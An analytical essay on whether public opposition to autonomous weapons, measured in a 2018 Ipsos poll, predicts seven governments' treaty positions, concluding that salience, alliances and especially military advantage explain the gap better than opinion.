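If governments followed public opinion on autonomous weapons, the countries with the most public opposition should be the strongest supporters of a treaty. The table compares the share of people in each country who opposed the weapons in a 2018 Ipsos poll with what their government has done since.

| Country | Opposed (%) | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
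| Turkey | 78 | On EU diplomats' list of governments resisting a treaty in 2026 |
| South Korea | 74 | On the same list |
| Germany | 72 | Proposed talks in 2026 that would leave open whether the result was binding |
| United States | 52 | Proposed discussing non-binding guidelines in 2026 |
| Brazil | 46 | Supports a binding treaty |
| Israel | 41 | Signalled reluctance before the 2026 conference |
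| India | 37 | Voted against a 2023 UN resolution on the weapons |

Public opinion and government positions hardly match. Brazil supports a binding treaty, though fewer than half of respondents there opposed autonomous weapons, while Turkey, where opposition was the highest of any country polled, is reportedly among those resisting one. India's government and public do seem to agree. In December 2023, India voted against a mild resolution that mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it, and Israel and Turkey abstained.

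Seven countries chosen for their contrasts cannot establish a general rule, and the EU diplomats' list may include governments that only wanted a softer text. But the experiment in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points to the same conclusion. Americans, Brazilians and Germans reacted similarly to the risk of error and the type of enemy, yet their governments took three different positions. Something other than public opinion probably explains much of that difference.

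In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, most respondents wanted the United States to work for a treaty. Most people YouGov polled in ten European countries in 2019 also wanted one, but none of their governments was then working for it, even in Belgium, where parliament had passed a resolution in July 2018 calling for a ban. The gap between public opinion and policy in these cases therefore cannot be explained by people opposing the weapons without wanting a treaty.

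Low salience is a better explanation. Few people are likely to choose a party because of its policy on autonomous weapons, so a government can safely ignore the majority's view on them. The Anthropic dispute brought the subject into American headlines in 2026, but the American delegation still went to Geneva that November wanting a non-binding outcome. This was a limited test of the explanation because the dispute had divided voters by party. Most of the administration's supporters sided with it, so it had little reason to change course.

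Alliance ties may also matter. Turkey, Germany and South Korea all depend on the United States for part of their defence and may not want to support rules it rejects. Yet most NATO members joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines even though the United States did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left that treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their departure suggests that governments give more weight to military need than to an ally's disapproval.

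Military advantage fits the table best. Israel makes the Harpy and India has bought it, Turkey exports armed drones, and South Korea has developed sentry guns for its border with the North. All four have hostile neighbours or recent experience of war. Brazil has a substantial arms industry but no comparable threat nearby, so it would lose less under a treaty. Since countries that face threats also tend to build weapons, the comparison can't show whether governments want to protect their security or their arms industries.

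Germany is the least clear case. Its governing parties promised in 2018 and 2021 to seek an international ban on weapons outside human control, which matches what most Germans told Ipsos. Its softer 2026 proposal may have been a retreat from that promise, or an attempt to keep Russia and the United States in the talks.

A government and its public may agree without the public having influenced the government. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* describes research by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, who argue that people know little about arms control and so take cues from experts and politicians. Indians may favour autonomous weapons partly because their leaders present new military technology as a source of national strength. Comparing countries at a single point in time cannot show whether leaders shaped public opinion or responded to it.

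Changes over time are a slightly better test, because a country's allies and enemies usually change more slowly than its poll results. In the Ipsos polls, opposition rose by 10 points in the United States between the first and third rounds, and by 12 points in Israel between the second and third. Neither government endorsed a binding treaty. If real, these increases were at least as large as any effect of the label that Carpenter's 2013 experiment was likely to have missed. If increases of that size did not persuade either government, a few extra points of opposition from the words "killer robots" probably would not do so alone.
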